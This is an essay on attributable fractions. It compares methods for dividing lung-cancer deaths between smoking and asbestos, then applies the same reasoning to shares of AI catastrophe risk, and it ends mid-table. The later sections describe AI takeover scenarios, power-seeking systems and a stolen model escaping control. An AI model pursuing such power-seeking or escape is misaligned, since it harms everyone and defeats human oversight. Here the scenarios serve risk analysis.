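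According to Havender, the paper never went to a scientific journal, and at least seven of its ten contributors later disavowed its most sensational claims. Havender was hostile to the paper and wrote for readers who distrusted regulators, and he says little about why the contributors disavowed those claims. He also leaves out the argument about overlap. In the passages he quotes, Doll and Peto do not dispute that a cancer can be due to both smoking and asbestos.

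### A table that came to 97%

Doll and Peto made their criticism in a review for the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. According to the National Cancer Institute's *Avoidable Causes of Cancer*, the earlier claim of at least 20% for occupation had prompted the government's interest. Doll and Peto's *The causes of cancer* (1981) attributed 30% of US cancer deaths to tobacco and provisionally 4% to occupation, with lung cancer the largest part of the 4%. Their best guess for diet was 35%, and they put infections at 10%. Their table also has smaller entries for alcohol, pollution and other factors, and it adds up to 97% if the two entries of "less than 1%" are counted as 1% each.

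Doll and Peto accepted that the true total must be more than 100%, because one cancer can have two or more causes. Their total of 97% was close to 100% by coincidence. Their range for diet alone was 10% to 70%, which would put the total anywhere from 72% to 132%. Treating the table as a complete division of cancer among its causes would repeat Wynder and Gori's mistake.

The fallacy doesn't undermine the 4%, which did not come from subtracting the other causes from 100%. The figure could be wrong for other reasons, such as missing data on workplace carcinogens. *Burden of cancer at work* (2008), a British study, gives the uncertainty range for the 4% as 2% to 8%. Doll and Peto proposed resolving the question with a case–control study of lung cancer two or three times as large as the then recent national study of bladder cancer.

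Their figure should be compared with the 1978 projection cautiously, because they estimated deaths occurring at the time and the agencies were predicting future ones. Asbestos cancers appear decades after exposure, so Bridbord and colleagues had good reason to expect more of them. Still, 4% of about 400,000 cancer deaths a year is 16,000 for all occupational causes, and the projection for asbestos alone was about four times that.

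A fairer comparison is with the 1982 projection by Nicholson, Perkel and Selikoff. In *Occupational Exposure to Asbestos*, they estimated that asbestos was causing about 8,200 cancer deaths a year in the United States and that the number would rise to about 9,700 by 2000 before declining. That peak is a sixth of the lower end of the 1978 range. Selikoff had no wish to play down asbestos, and the agencies had taken their risk figures from his own studies. He and his co-authors also counted far more exposed workers, 27.5 million between 1940 and 1979, compared with the agencies' 8 to 11 million. Their estimate of deaths was lower because they estimated how much asbestos people in each occupation had breathed and for how long.

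The agencies were right that a high smoking share does not rule out a high asbestos share, because the two causes overlap. But their estimate for asbestos was about six to eight times too high. The overlap played no part in that estimate, which they reached by multiplying numbers of workers by risks. Wynder and Gori's figures of 4% for men and 2% for women came from a faulty method and from what they called educated estimates, but were much closer to what Doll and Peto later found.

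### How current estimates handle overlap

Modern estimates usually give a joint fraction for a whole list of causes as well as a share for each. *The global, regional, and national burden of cancer, 1990–2023* attributes 41.7% of the world's cancer deaths in 2023 to 44 risk factors together, and 21.4% to tobacco. The difference, 20.3%, is the share of deaths that removing the other factors would prevent if tobacco were already gone. Their full share also includes deaths from cancers that needed both tobacco and one of the others.

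*Global, regional, and national burden of oral cancer from 1990 to 2021*, which uses an earlier round of the same project, describes a hierarchy of risk factors that prevents double counting. Its example is smoking, which is part of total tobacco use, so adding the two would count the same cigarettes twice. Smoking and alcohol are separate exposures, so a mouth cancer that needed both belongs in both shares.

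IARC's *Global and regional cancer burden attributable to modifiable risk factors* (2026), the newest global estimate, attributes 7.1 million of the 18.7 million new cancers in 2022 (38%) to 30 risk factors, including asbestos and 12 other workplace carcinogens. IARC states that its method largely treats the exposures as independent and so cannot fully capture how they interact or how some tend to occur in the same people.

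Under that kind of assumption, researchers commonly combine two shares by multiplying the parts that would remain:

joint fraction = 1 − (1 − first share) × (1 − second share).

For the made-up population with 10% exposed to asbestos, this is 1 − 0.17 × 0.72, or 88%, which is correct. The formula works there because the two exposures are independent and their effects nearly multiply. If the effects only added, the shares would be 78% and 7%, and the formula would give 79% instead of the true joint fraction of 84%. If all the asbestos workers smoked, the shares would be 86% and 42%, and the formula would overstate the joint fraction, giving 92% instead of 90%.

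## Methods that make the shares add up to 100%

Rowe, Powell and Flanders (2004), in *Why Population Attributable Fractions Can Sum to More Than One*, point out that the usual calculation removes each cause while all the others are still in place. The smoking share of 90% is calculated as if the insulation workers still worked with asbestos, and the asbestos share of 80% as if they still smoked. These scenarios are mutually exclusive, so Rowe and colleagues conclude that nobody should add the two shares.

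Some uses require shares that can be added together. If a health service spent $100 million on treating these men and billed cigarette makers for 90% of it and asbestos companies for 80%, it would recover $170 million. Epidemiologists have devised several ways to avoid this double counting. All of them attribute 98% of the deaths to smoking, asbestos or both, but they differ in how they allocate the 72% that needed both.

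### Removing one cause after the other

In 1995 Geir Egil Eide and Olaf Gefeller proposed the sequential attributable fraction. This is the extra share of disease that removing a cause would prevent once certain other causes had already gone. For the insulators who smoked, removing smoking first prevents the usual 90% of deaths. Removing asbestos next prevents only another

(58.4 − 11.3) / 601.6 = 8%.

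In the opposite order, asbestos gets its usual 80%, and smoking gets

(122.6 − 11.3) / 601.6 = 18.5%.

The shares add up to 98% in either order, because the death rate starts at 601.6 and ends at 11.3 both ways. *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions* notes that the order doesn't change the total, however many causes there are. But the share for the exposure removed first includes all the deaths that needed both, so the asbestos share is 80% if asbestos is removed first and 8% if smoking is.

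Sometimes there is a good reason to choose one order. *Estimating and displaying population attributable fractions using the R package*, a guide to current software, suggests sequential fractions for health programmes that start one after another. If a country has already banned asbestos, for example, the useful figure for a later anti-smoking campaign is the additional share of lung cancers it would prevent. Mason and Tu (2008), in *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects*, instead put the causes in the order in which they act.

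Taking causes in a set order works best when one leads to another, as when a poor diet raises blood pressure. Improving people's diets would then prevent some strokes and also leave fewer people with high blood pressure for the next programme to treat. According to *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions*, the usual calculations allow for the prevented strokes but not for the fall in high blood pressure, which can bias the results. Smoking doesn't cause anyone to work with asbestos, or the reverse, so this approach gives no order for the insulators.

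### Averaging the orders

Eide and Gefeller's answer was to average over every possible order, which gives the average attributable fraction. Ferguson, Alvarez-Iglesias and colleagues (2016), in *Estimating average attributable fractions with confidence intervals*, describe how Eide and Gefeller applied it to chronic cough in Hordaland, Norway, with smoking, dust or gas at work, and place of residence as the three risk factors. For the insulators there are only two orders:

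smoking: (90.3 + 18.5) / 2 = 54%

asbestos: (79.6 + 7.8) / 2 = 44%.

The remaining 2% is the background. Splitting the overlap in half gives the same result. Of every 1,000 deaths, 718 needed both exposures, so each exposure gets 359 of them. Smoking also gets the 185 deaths due to smoking alone, for a total of 544, and asbestos gets the 78 due to asbestos alone, for a total of 437.

Ten causes can be removed in more than 3.6 million different orders, and the number grows quickly as causes are added. Ferguson and colleagues reduce the computation because the effect of removing a cause depends on which others have already been removed, not on their order, and ten causes have only 1,024 combinations. For longer lists, researchers can average over a random sample of orders.

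The average attributable fraction is an example of the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a way to divide the winnings of a game among cooperating players. Players join one at a time, and a player's Shapley value is the amount the winnings rise when that player joins, averaged over all possible orders of joining. Here the players are the two exposures and the winnings are the extra deaths. Smoking adds 111.3 deaths per 100,000 person-years if it comes first and 543.2 if it comes after asbestos. The average is about 327, or 54% of 601.6.

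*Climate-model factor separation with Shapley values and efficient sampling* (2026) proves that, for any number of factors, averaging over the orders is the same as dividing each interaction equally among the factors involved in it. A death that needed three causes would count one-third towards each.

The main theoretical argument for the Shapley value is that it is the only division that meets four conditions, which *Explaining the "Why"* (2026) lists:

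- The shares add up to the whole.
- A player who never adds anything gets nothing.
- Two players who always add the same amount get equal shares.
- If one game is the sum of two others, each player's share in it is the sum of that player's shares in the other two.

The last condition is the least obvious. It lets us treat the 718 deaths that needed both exposures as a separate game. In that game neither exposure causes any deaths without the other, so the third condition gives them equal shares. Someone who thinks smoking should get more of the 718 because it is more dangerous by itself would have to reject the last condition, and nothing about lung cancer shows that doing so would be wrong.

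An average alone also doesn't show how much the order matters. *Uncertainty of the Shapley Value* (Kargin, 2018) proposes measuring how widely the results spread around the average. For the insulators, the average smoking share is 54%, but one order gives a share 36 percentage points higher and the other gives one 36 points lower. In a heart-attack study by Land and Gefeller, which Kargin uses as an example, smoking has an average share of 21% with a spread of 11 points. Kargin uses this spread to test whether the shares are statistically significant. That seems a mistake, because the spread comes from differences between the orders, which collecting more data would not remove.

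### Splitting the overlap in proportion

Another scheme gives the more dangerous exposure more of the overlap. Smoking alone adds 111.3 deaths per 100,000 person-years and asbestos alone adds 47.1, so smoking accounts for 70% of their total of 158.4. It therefore gets 70% of the 431.9 deaths per 100,000 that needed both exposures, which is about 303.5, and asbestos gets the other 128.4. Adding back the separate effects gives

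smoking: (111.3 + 303.5) / 601.6 = 69%

asbestos: (47.1 + 128.4) / 601.6 = 29%.

These shares also add up to 98%, but smoking's share is more than twice that of asbestos, whereas averaging gives smoking 54% and asbestos 44%. Another way to divide "in proportion" is to shrink the original shares of 90% and 80% by the same factor until they total 98%, which gives 52% and 46%.

Proportional splitting is also very sensitive to the death rate of insulators who never smoked, the least certain of the rates. If that rate varies across its 95% interval and the others stay the same, the asbestos share ranges from 4% to 54% under proportional splitting, but only from 40% to 51% under averaging. The ordinary asbestos share stays at 80%. Proportional splitting can't be used when neither cause has any effect alone, because there is no proportion to split by. This happens with the genes and the yellow corn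 that together give some chickens yellow legs.

### Causal-pie weights

Epidemiologists often draw a sufficient cause as a pie, with its component causes as the slices. In *Weighing the Causal Pies in Case-Control Studies*, Liao and Lee (2010) give each class of pie its own weight, including the class that contains both exposures.

Chen and Lee (2018) explain the model behind this in *Attributing diseases to multiple pathways*. Each pie has some unknown slices, which turn up at random but at a constant average rate. A person falls ill when the last missing slice of any pie arrives. They assume that the exposures never prevent disease and that two pies are never completed at the same moment. The chance that a particular class of pie caused a case is then the rate for that class divided by the total rate.

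For men who smoked and worked with asbestos, the weights are the four parts of their death rate: 2% for background, 8% for asbestos without smoking, 18.5% for smoking without asbestos and 72% for both. They add up to 100% without anyone having to divide the 72% between smoking and asbestos.

Chen and Lee say it "makes no sense" for attributable fractions to total more than 100%. But to find out what an intervention would achieve, they add the shares of all the pathways it blocks. For the insulators, this gives 90% for smoking and 80% for asbestos, which again add up to 170%.

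For questions of liability, Chen and Lee count half of a joint pathway towards each exposure because, they say, nothing shows which path the disease is more likely to have taken. This is a weak reason, because a joint pathway requires both exposures, so both contributed to every case it caused. Counting half is a rule for sharing responsibility, and for the insulators it produces the same shares as averaging, 54% and 44%.

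| Method | Smoking | Asbestos | Not assigned to either | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate attributable fractions | 90% | 80% | n/a | What share of deaths would not have occurred without this exposure? |
| Sequential, smoking removed first | 90% | 8% | 2% | What would removing asbestos add if smoking had already gone? |
| Sequential, asbestos removed first | 18.5% | 80% | 2% | What would removing smoking add if asbestos had already gone? |
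| Average of both orders | 54% | 44% | 2% | How should we divide the deaths if the exposures share the overlap equally? |
| Proportional splitting | 69% | 29% | 2% | How should we divide them if the overlap follows the separate effects? |
| Causal-pie weights | 18.5% | 8% | 72% joint, 2% background | What share of deaths came from each kind of sufficient cause? |

### Whether data can choose between the methods

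Columbia Public Health's *Adjusted Attributable Fractions*, a guide to these methods, mentions a comparison that found average fractions more plausible than sequential ones. It adds that there is no statistical test or other empirical way to compare the approaches. A bigger study of insulators would give more accurate death rates, but the methods in the table would still produce different shares from those same rates.

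Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome*, show how much the results can differ between methods. They use a study from Telemark in Norway, where the risk of lung cancer was 0.12% with neither exposure, 0.67% with asbestos only, 0.95% with smoking only and 4.51% with both. The separate shares for people with both exposures are 85% for smoking and 79% for asbestos. Luo and colleagues sort the cancers into types, such as those that needed both exposures and those that smoking alone would have caused, and then apply four rules for sharing responsibility within each type.

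| Rule | Smoking | Asbestos | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposures that played a part share equally | 52% | 46% | 3% |
| Personal vulnerability gets a large share | 33% | 30% | 37% |
| Smoking gets extra weight | 61–62% | 35–36% | 2% |
| Asbestos at work gets extra weight | 40–41% | 56–57% | 2% |

One of the weighted rules gives smoking more than half of the responsibility and the other gives asbestos more than half, although the risks are identical. The last rule reflects a judgement that negligent employers are more to blame than smokers, and it gives asbestos a fifth of the responsibility even for cancers that smoking would have caused anyway. Luo and colleagues leave the choice of rule to experts in the relevant field. The choice matters less when one exposure does most of the harm by itself. When Luo and colleagues raised the risk from asbestos alone to 4%, asbestos had the largest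 share under all four rules.

The first rule gives the same formula as averaging the two removal orders. It gives an exact answer even though nobody knows how many of the cancers would have occurred with either exposure alone. For given risks, each extra case that would have occurred with either one alone means one more case that needed both exposures, one fewer due to smoking only and one fewer due to asbestos only. Smoking gains half of each of the two extra cases and loses one whole case, so its share does not change. Under the two weighted rules, these gains and losses do not cancel out, so those rules give ranges.

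Equal sharing still depends on which causes are on the list. Suppose that all 718 deaths that needed both smoking and asbestos also needed a certain gene variant, and that the variant played no part in the other deaths. If researchers add the variant to the list, each of the three causes gets a third of the 718. The average share for smoking falls from 54% to 42%, and that for asbestos from 44% to 32%. Smoking is as dangerous as before, and 90% of the deaths still would not have occurred without it. Since most of the other component causes of lung cancer are unknown, the 54% is smoking's share only among the causes that researchers chose to include.

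### When a forced total is worth having

Defenders of average fractions want to describe how much each risk factor on a long list contributes to a disease. Ferguson and colleagues say this may help in deciding which factors to target. Readers often add up the entries in such a list, and with average fractions the total is the share of disease that removing all the causes would prevent. *Approaches to quantify the contribution of multiple anemia risk factors* adds that averaging gives a single figure for each cause and avoids an arbitrary order of removal. However, averaging gives every order equal weight, which is also a choice.

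The argument is strongest when there is a fixed sum to divide, such as a compensation fund or the $100 million in medical costs. Even Klebe and colleagues, who say the joint effect of smoking and asbestos cannot be divided, accept that some claims for damages may need apportionment. They call all such methods "contrived mathematical models" that cannot perfectly reflect the biology. Courts do not always divide responsibility. In a 2011 case that Luo and colleagues describe, the UK Supreme Court held a workplace exposure fully responsible for a mesothelioma, although the exposure had raised the risk by only about 18%.

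Levine takes a stricter view and agrees with the statistician Oscar Kempthorne that dividing up causation is meaningless when several causes act together. Krieger (2017) argues in *Health Equity and the Fallacy of Treating Causes of Population Health* that forcing causes to total 100% has misled public health for decades, and blames the old habit of setting nature against nurture. One of Krieger's examples is County Health Rankings, an American website that gives social and economic factors a weight of 40%, health behaviours 30%, clinical care 20% and the physical environment 10%. A study meant to support these weights found that the four factors together explained an average of only 54% of the differences in health between counties in the same state. The figure ranged from 2.7% in Arizona to 87.2% in Wyoming.

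Krieger also gives the example of a 2015 paper in *Science*, in which Cristian Tomasetti and Bert Vogelstein found that cancer is more common in tissues whose stem cells divide more often. The correlation was 0.81, and squaring this gives 65%, the proportion of the differences between tissues that cell division explains statistically. Tomasetti and Vogelstein concluded that the environment or inheritance accounted for only a third of these differences, and many people took this to mean that two-thirds of cancers are due to bad luck.

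Clarice Weinberg and Dmitri Zaykin replied with a thought experiment in which a new carcinogen doubles the rate of every type of cancer. Half of all cancers would then be due to the carcinogen, but the correlation would stay the same, so cell division would still "explain" two-thirds of the differences.

Krieger goes too far in saying that the shares of different causes must total more than 100%, since they don't when the effects add. The article's two worked examples are also wrong. If 30% of cases had the exposure, rate ratios of 3 and 2 give fractions of 20% and 15%, not the 80% and 45% Krieger reports. But the main criticism is sound, and it applies to average fractions whenever someone presents them as a fact about the disease.

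Krieger would rather estimate the effects of particular changes. For example, a study of raising New York City's minimum wage to $15 an hour found that the increase could have prevented 2,800 to 5,500 premature deaths. Estimates like this don't have to add up to a set total with the effects of other policies.

When shares are forced to add up to 100%, readers may mistake them for forecasts of how many deaths prevention would avoid. They could take "54% of these deaths were due to smoking" to mean that 540 of every 1,000 would not have occurred had the men never smoked, when the correct number is about 900. For asbestos, readers would infer about 440 deaths from the average share, when the correct number is about 800. Anyone who used that share to compare the cost of asbestos controls with the lives saved would therefore undervalue the controls by almost half.

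## What "this share of AI risk is due to one source" can mean

Researchers also divide the risk of a catastrophe from advanced AI among its sources, and they usually name four. An AI system may pursue goals that its makers did not intend (misalignment). People may deliberately misuse AI, for example to build weapons or attack computer networks. A system may cause an accident because it is unreliable. Competition between companies or countries may push them to release unsafe systems. *The AI risk repository* by Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), a catalogue of AI risks that others have described, includes all four among its 24 categories. Competition does much of its harm through the other three, so a catastrophe that it helps to cause will usually have a second source.

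Someone who says that 60% of AI risk is due to misalignment could mean at least three things:

- If we imagine all the ways AI could cause a catastrophe and file each under one heading, 60% of the probability goes under "misalignment".
- Of the risks in some published list, 60% are about misalignment.
- If nobody ever built a misaligned system, the risk would be 60% lower.

Only the third kind of percentage is an attributable fraction, like the 90% for smoking and the 80% for asbestos. There are no death rates for AI catastrophes, so the first and third kinds come from people's judgement. The second comes from counting what people have written.

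### One heading for each catastrophe

The first kind is a classification share. A well-known example is Clarke, Carlier and Schuett's *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021). In August 2020 they sent questions to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. Respondents had to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, meaning one that destroys humanity's long-term potential. They then gave the probability that it had happened in each of five ways, or in some other way:

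- A single AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes able to take over the world.
- Training accidentally produces several AI systems that seek influence, and humans die out or permanently lose all control of the future.
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humans permanently lose some of their influence.
- Developments in AI contribute to a catastrophic war between humans.
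- Someone deliberately misuses AI.

The average answer was between 15% and 18% for each of these scenarios and 25% for "other", which comes to roughly 100%. The medians were lower, at 10% to 12.5% for the five scenarios and 20% for "other". They add up to no more than 83%, which is possible because medians don't have to add up to 100% even when each person's answers do.

Clarke and colleagues wrote exclusions into the scenarios to keep them separate. The third scenario excluded any catastrophe that also fitted one of the first two, and the misuse scenario excluded misuse in a war that would not have happened without AI. The war scenario covered only catastrophes whose immediate cause was deliberate human action. If a war led a government to deploy a hostile AI system in a hurry, and the system then took over, the catastrophe would presumably count under one of the first two scenarios, and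 the war would get no share, even if the takeover could not have happened without it. In the online discussion of *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, Schuett acknowledged that the scenarios were not perfectly exclusive, and advised readers to treat the results only as signposts to what people find plausible.

Respondents also disagreed widely, which the averages don't show. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70% or more, yet 64% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least three of the options. The median respondent rated their confidence at 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

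The median respondent gave the first three scenarios a combined probability of 50%. As a classification share, it is correct to say that half of AI existential risk comes from misaligned systems, but solving misalignment wouldn't necessarily halve the risk. Some of the catastrophes classified as war or misuse might also require a misaligned system, and some of those classified as misalignment might be replaced by other catastrophes if they were prevented.

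A classification share can also fall when nothing about the source has changed. In the same survey, 69% of respondents had lowered their probability for the first scenario since they entered the field. Clarke and colleagues pointed out that these respondents may have come to think other catastrophes were more likely to happen first, rather than that a takeover by a single system was less plausible.

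Classification shares are the right measure for forecasting which kind of catastrophe will come first. Only one kind can come first, so the probabilities should total 100%, provided there is a rule for mixed cases. A government agency could use such a forecast to decide which warning signs to watch for or which emergency plan to write first. Assigning each case to only one category is especially natural for existential catastrophes, since humanity is unlikely to go through more than one.

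### A survey without the single heading

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran a Delphi study in late 2025, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers. Each of the 272 experts rated the categories they knew about, out of the repository's 24. For each one, they estimated the probability of a catastrophe by late 2030 if governments and companies took no extra measures against AI risks. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, a much lower threshold than in the 2020 survey.

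The average probability was 21.5% for dangerous capabilities, 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks, 18.0% for the centralization of power, 16.6% for competitive dynamics and 12.8% for false information. These five add up to 90%. Thirteen more categories had probabilities of at least 10%, and the remaining six had at least 5%, so the total for all 24 is at least 250%.

This total makes sense because the experts estimated a separate probability for each category, and several categories could lead to catastrophe in the same five years. The categories also overlap. Saeri and colleagues define dangerous capabilities as abilities, such as designing weapons, that could cause mass harm through misuse, misalignment or accident. Their example of an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon plausibly belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

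Saeri and colleagues did not ask how likely it is that at least one catastrophe will happen, and their figures do not give that probability. They warn that the outcomes are probably correlated. Taking the averages for the five categories above at face value, the probability would be 63% if the categories were independent. It could be as low as 21.5%, if the other four lead to catastrophe only when dangerous capabilities do, or as high as 90%, if no two ever lead to catastrophe together. Without knowing this probability, nobody can turn the 21.5% for dangerous capabilities into a share of total AI risk.

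### Counting entries in a list

The second kind of percentage comes from counting. Slattery and colleagues collected 1,725 risks from 74 documents that classify the dangers of AI, and had enough information to sort 1,480 of them by cause. They attributed 42% to decisions or actions by AI systems and 38% to those by humans. They labelled the remaining 21% "other" because the risks arise from humans and AI together or their cause was unclear. (The three add up to 101% because of rounding.) They also classified 62% of the risks as arising after a system is deployed and 13% as arising before. The rest arise at both stages or have no stated timing.

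These percentages measure what authors write about. A danger that 30 documents mention can count 30 times, and an author who splits one danger into five subcategories can add five entries instead of one. Slattery and colleagues say that the repository does not capture how likely or severe the risks are, or how they interact.

The percentages can therefore change even if the risks stay the same. Version 4 of the repository, released in December 2025, added nine documents and about 200 risk categories, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025). Suppose the next update added ten documents that each listed 20 ways for people to misuse AI. The human share would rise from 38% to 45% and the AI share would fall from 42% to 37%, making humans the leading cause in the repository.

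A low count may even mean a risk deserves more attention. Interactions between AI systems appear in only 7% of the documents, and Slattery and colleagues suggest that future lists should cover them better because AI systems increasingly act on their own. They also worry that the small share of listed risks that arise before deployment could mean such risks are being overlooked.

Yet the same paper includes advice that treats the counts more like shares of a problem to be solved. Slattery and colleagues suggest that regulators could design targeted measures, using training requirements for "the 37% of risks attributed to human decisions" and technical standards for "the 42% from AI system actions". (Their results give the first figure as 38%.) This 2026 statement assigns shares of AI risks to sources, and its percentages are counts of entries, so the wording is accurate as long as "risks"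 means items in the database. But a regulator dividing a budget would need to know how much harm each measure could prevent, which the counts don't measure.

The advice also assigns one kind of remedy to each group of risks, though many of the risks could have several. Under the repository's own definition of misalignment, humans may introduce the problem while designing a system, so better training for developers might prevent some harms in the 42%. Technical standards could prevent some in the 37%, for instance by requiring systems to refuse to help with weapons. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that many "AI risks" require human intervention during design, development or governance.

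The "other" group hides any overlap between human and AI errors. Suppose all 1,480 entries were equally likely to cause a catastrophe, and every entry under "other" needed both a human error and an AI error. Removing the human errors would prevent 59% of catastrophes (38% + 21%), and removing the AI errors would prevent 63% (42% + 21%). In reality, some entries are under "other" only because the original author didn't name a cause, so the size of the overlap is unknown.

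### How far the risk would fall

The third kind of percentage is an attributable fraction, calculated here from estimated probabilities instead of death rates. For example, if ending misuse would reduce the risk from 10% to 4%, misuse accounts for 60% of the original risk.

The argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) makes such fractions easy to calculate. Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, broke one route to catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and estimated the probability of each, given that the earlier ones were true.

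| Premise | Probability | Share of this risk removed if the premise were false |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand the uses of power | 65% | 100% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 100% |
| It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 100% |
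| Some of them do seek power in this way, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 100% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 100% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% |
| All six together | about 5% | The shares total 600% |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives 5.1%. All six premises must be true for this route, so making any one false would reduce the 5.1% to zero. Each premise therefore accounts for 100% of this risk, and the six shares total 600%. Rothman and Greenland's electric light example works the same way.

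A premise's share does not depend on how likely the premise is. Carlsmith gave the third premise a probability of 40% and the sixth 95%, but both have a share of 100%. Halving the probability of any one premise, however likely it is, halves the total to 2.6% if the other estimates stay the same.

The shares also don't depend on the size of the total, which is much less certain. When Carlsmith tried low and high estimates for the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and in May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Someone who now considers the first premise certain and keeps his original estimates for the others would get 7.9%. In all these cases, each premise still accounts for all of the risk that the argument describes.

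The sum of 600%, however, depends on how many premises the argument is divided into. In an appendix, Carlsmith restates it with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. Each premise still has a share of 100%, so the total falls to 300% even though the risk is the same.

Several of the usual sources of risk can contribute to the same catastrophe in this argument. The third premise is about how hard it is to avoid misalignment. Competition matters for the fourth premise, because Carlsmith expects less responsible developers to use risky systems first and others to feel pressure to follow. Someone filling in the 2020 survey would probably classify the resulting catastrophe under one of the misalignment scenarios. But if less competition would have kept the systems out of use, the catastrophe was also due to competition.

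A share of 100% does not mean that anyone can remove the source. The fraction shows what would follow if a premise were false, not how hard or expensive it would be to make it false. The sixth premise is a judgement about how bad it would be for humans to lose power permanently, and no regulation could make it false. The second would also be hard to change, since useful systems attract buyers.

The figure of 100% also applies only to catastrophes that follow this exact route. Carlsmith notes that AI systems could seize power even if some of the premises were false. For instance, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive. He would add a percentage point or two to the 5% for such cases. Suppose the total risk from power-seeking AI is 6%, and a 1% risk would remain in a world without strong incentives. The share due to incentives is then (6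 − 1)/6, or 83%.

The share becomes smaller again if the total includes other kinds of AI catastrophe. Carlsmith leaves out cases where AI gives power to the wrong people, and cases where misalignment does damage without any attempt to gain power. If all AI catastrophes together had a probability of 10%, and the six-premise route made up 5 points of that, each premise would account for at least half of the total, as long as making it false did not raise the other risks. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI*, a forum post about Carlsmith's draft, said that a narrow definition of misalignment risk lowers the estimate for misalignment by moving some dangers into the general category of AI risk. The commenter therefore also asked for an estimate of AI risk as a whole, which is the denominator needed to calculate any share.

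### Mitigation is not the same as removal

The 2026 Delphi study comes close to measuring attributable fractions, because its experts also gave a second set of probabilities for a scenario in which governments and organizations make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce AI risks.

| Category | Probability of catastrophe with no extra measures | With pragmatic measures | Approximate fall as a share of the first figure |
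|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 43% |
| Centralization of power | 18.0% | 11% | 39% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% | 47% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |

The experts judged that pragmatic measures would remove 47% of misalignment risk. This is not the share of all AI risk that is due to misalignment. To calculate that share, we would need the probability of any AI catastrophe both with and without misaligned systems, and Saeri and colleagues did not ask the experts for either.

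The second scenario also changed everything at once, so the 8-point fall for misalignment need not come from work on misalignment itself. For example, measures against competition could make companies test their systems for longer, which might also reduce misalignment risk. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of the measures short and accept that different experts may have imagined different policies, so Levine's objection about unspecified interventions applies here too.

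### Two false inferences

People who mix up these kinds of percentage can easily make two mistakes. One is to conclude that if 60% of the risk is misalignment, stopping misuse can prevent at most 40%. Suppose there are 100 catastrophes, with 60 filed under misalignment and 40 under misuse. In 25 of the 60, criminals steal a powerful system and remove its safeguards, and it then escapes their control and pursues its own goals. These 25 are filed under misalignment because the system did the final damage. But none of them would have happened without the theft, so stopping misuse would prevent 40 + 25, or 65 of the 100.

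Stopping misuse could also prevent less than 40% of the catastrophes. Suppose instead that none of the 60 misalignment cases involved misuse, but that in 15 of the 40 misuse cases a misaligned system would have caused a catastrophe soon afterwards anyway. Stopping misuse would then prevent only 25. The classification shares are 60% and 40% in both versions, so we can't use them to tell which version is true. To find out, we would need estimates of the risk with both sources, with each one alone and with neither, like the four death rates for the insulation workers. Philip Cole made the same mistake about smoking and work as causes of lung cancer.

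The other mistake is to conclude that someone must be wrong because the shares add up to more than 100%. Suppose one researcher estimates that solving misalignment would remove 70% of the risk from AI, and another estimates that ending the race between developers would remove 60%. The total is 130%, but both can be right. If they are, and neither change would create new dangers, at least 30% of the risk depends on both misalignment and the race. The researchers may even agree completely about how a catastrophe would happen. Carlsmith's six shares total 600%, and they come from a single consistent set of estimates.

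Sometimes a total above 100% reveals an error. Suppose the categories are exclusive, and a forecaster gives a 60% chance that the first AI catastrophe will be due to misalignment and a 50% chance that it will be due to misuse. That forecast is inconsistent. If one forecaster gives the first figure and another gives the second, each may be consistent, but they disagree, and at least one should change their estimate. It is also an error to claim that removing one source, or any group of sources, would prevent more than 100% of the risk.

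Other totals exceed 100% because survey respondents can choose more than one answer. Saeri and colleagues also asked each expert to choose the three risks that most concerned them. 26.8% of the experts chose weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice, and 23.5% chose the centralization of power, which came second. If everyone made three choices, the percentages for all 24 risks add up to 300%. The 26.8% is a share of experts, and it could be high for a risk that is frightening but unlikely. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth among the experts' top concerns but twentieth by estimated severity.

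## The four-group calculation applied to AI risk, and where the comparison fails

The four probabilities below are invented for this calculation, because neither the 2020 survey nor the 2026 Delphi study collected expert estimates of them. Each is the chance of an AI catastrophe within ten years. The two sources of risk are a model with goals its developer did not intend, and pressure to release the model before testing is finished.

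| Imagined world | Probability of catastrophe (invented) |
|---|---|
| Neither source | 0.2% |
| Unintended goals only | 2% |
| Pressure only | 1% |
| Both | 10% |

In the world with unintended goals only, the developer finishes its tests and usually discovers the problem. In the world with pressure only, the model does what the developer wants but is released half-tested, so it may fail in a dangerous job or help someone build a weapon. In the world with both, the developer releases the model before anyone has discovered its unintended goals.

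In the world with both sources, taking away the unintended goals would leave a risk of 1%, and taking away the pressure would leave 2%:

goals share = (10 − 1) / 10 = 90%

pressure share = (10 − 2) / 10 = 80%.

Removing both would leave a probability of 0.2%, so the joint attributable fraction is 98%. The two shares add up to 170%, so the overlap is 170 − 98, or 72%. The insulators' fractions were the same because the invented probabilities are in nearly the same proportions as the insulators' death rates.

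### When both shares are small

Now suppose that either source is almost as dangerous alone as the two are together.

| | First set (invented) | Second set (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither source | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Unintended goals only | 2% | 9% |
| Pressure only | 1% | 9% |
| Both | 10% | 10% |
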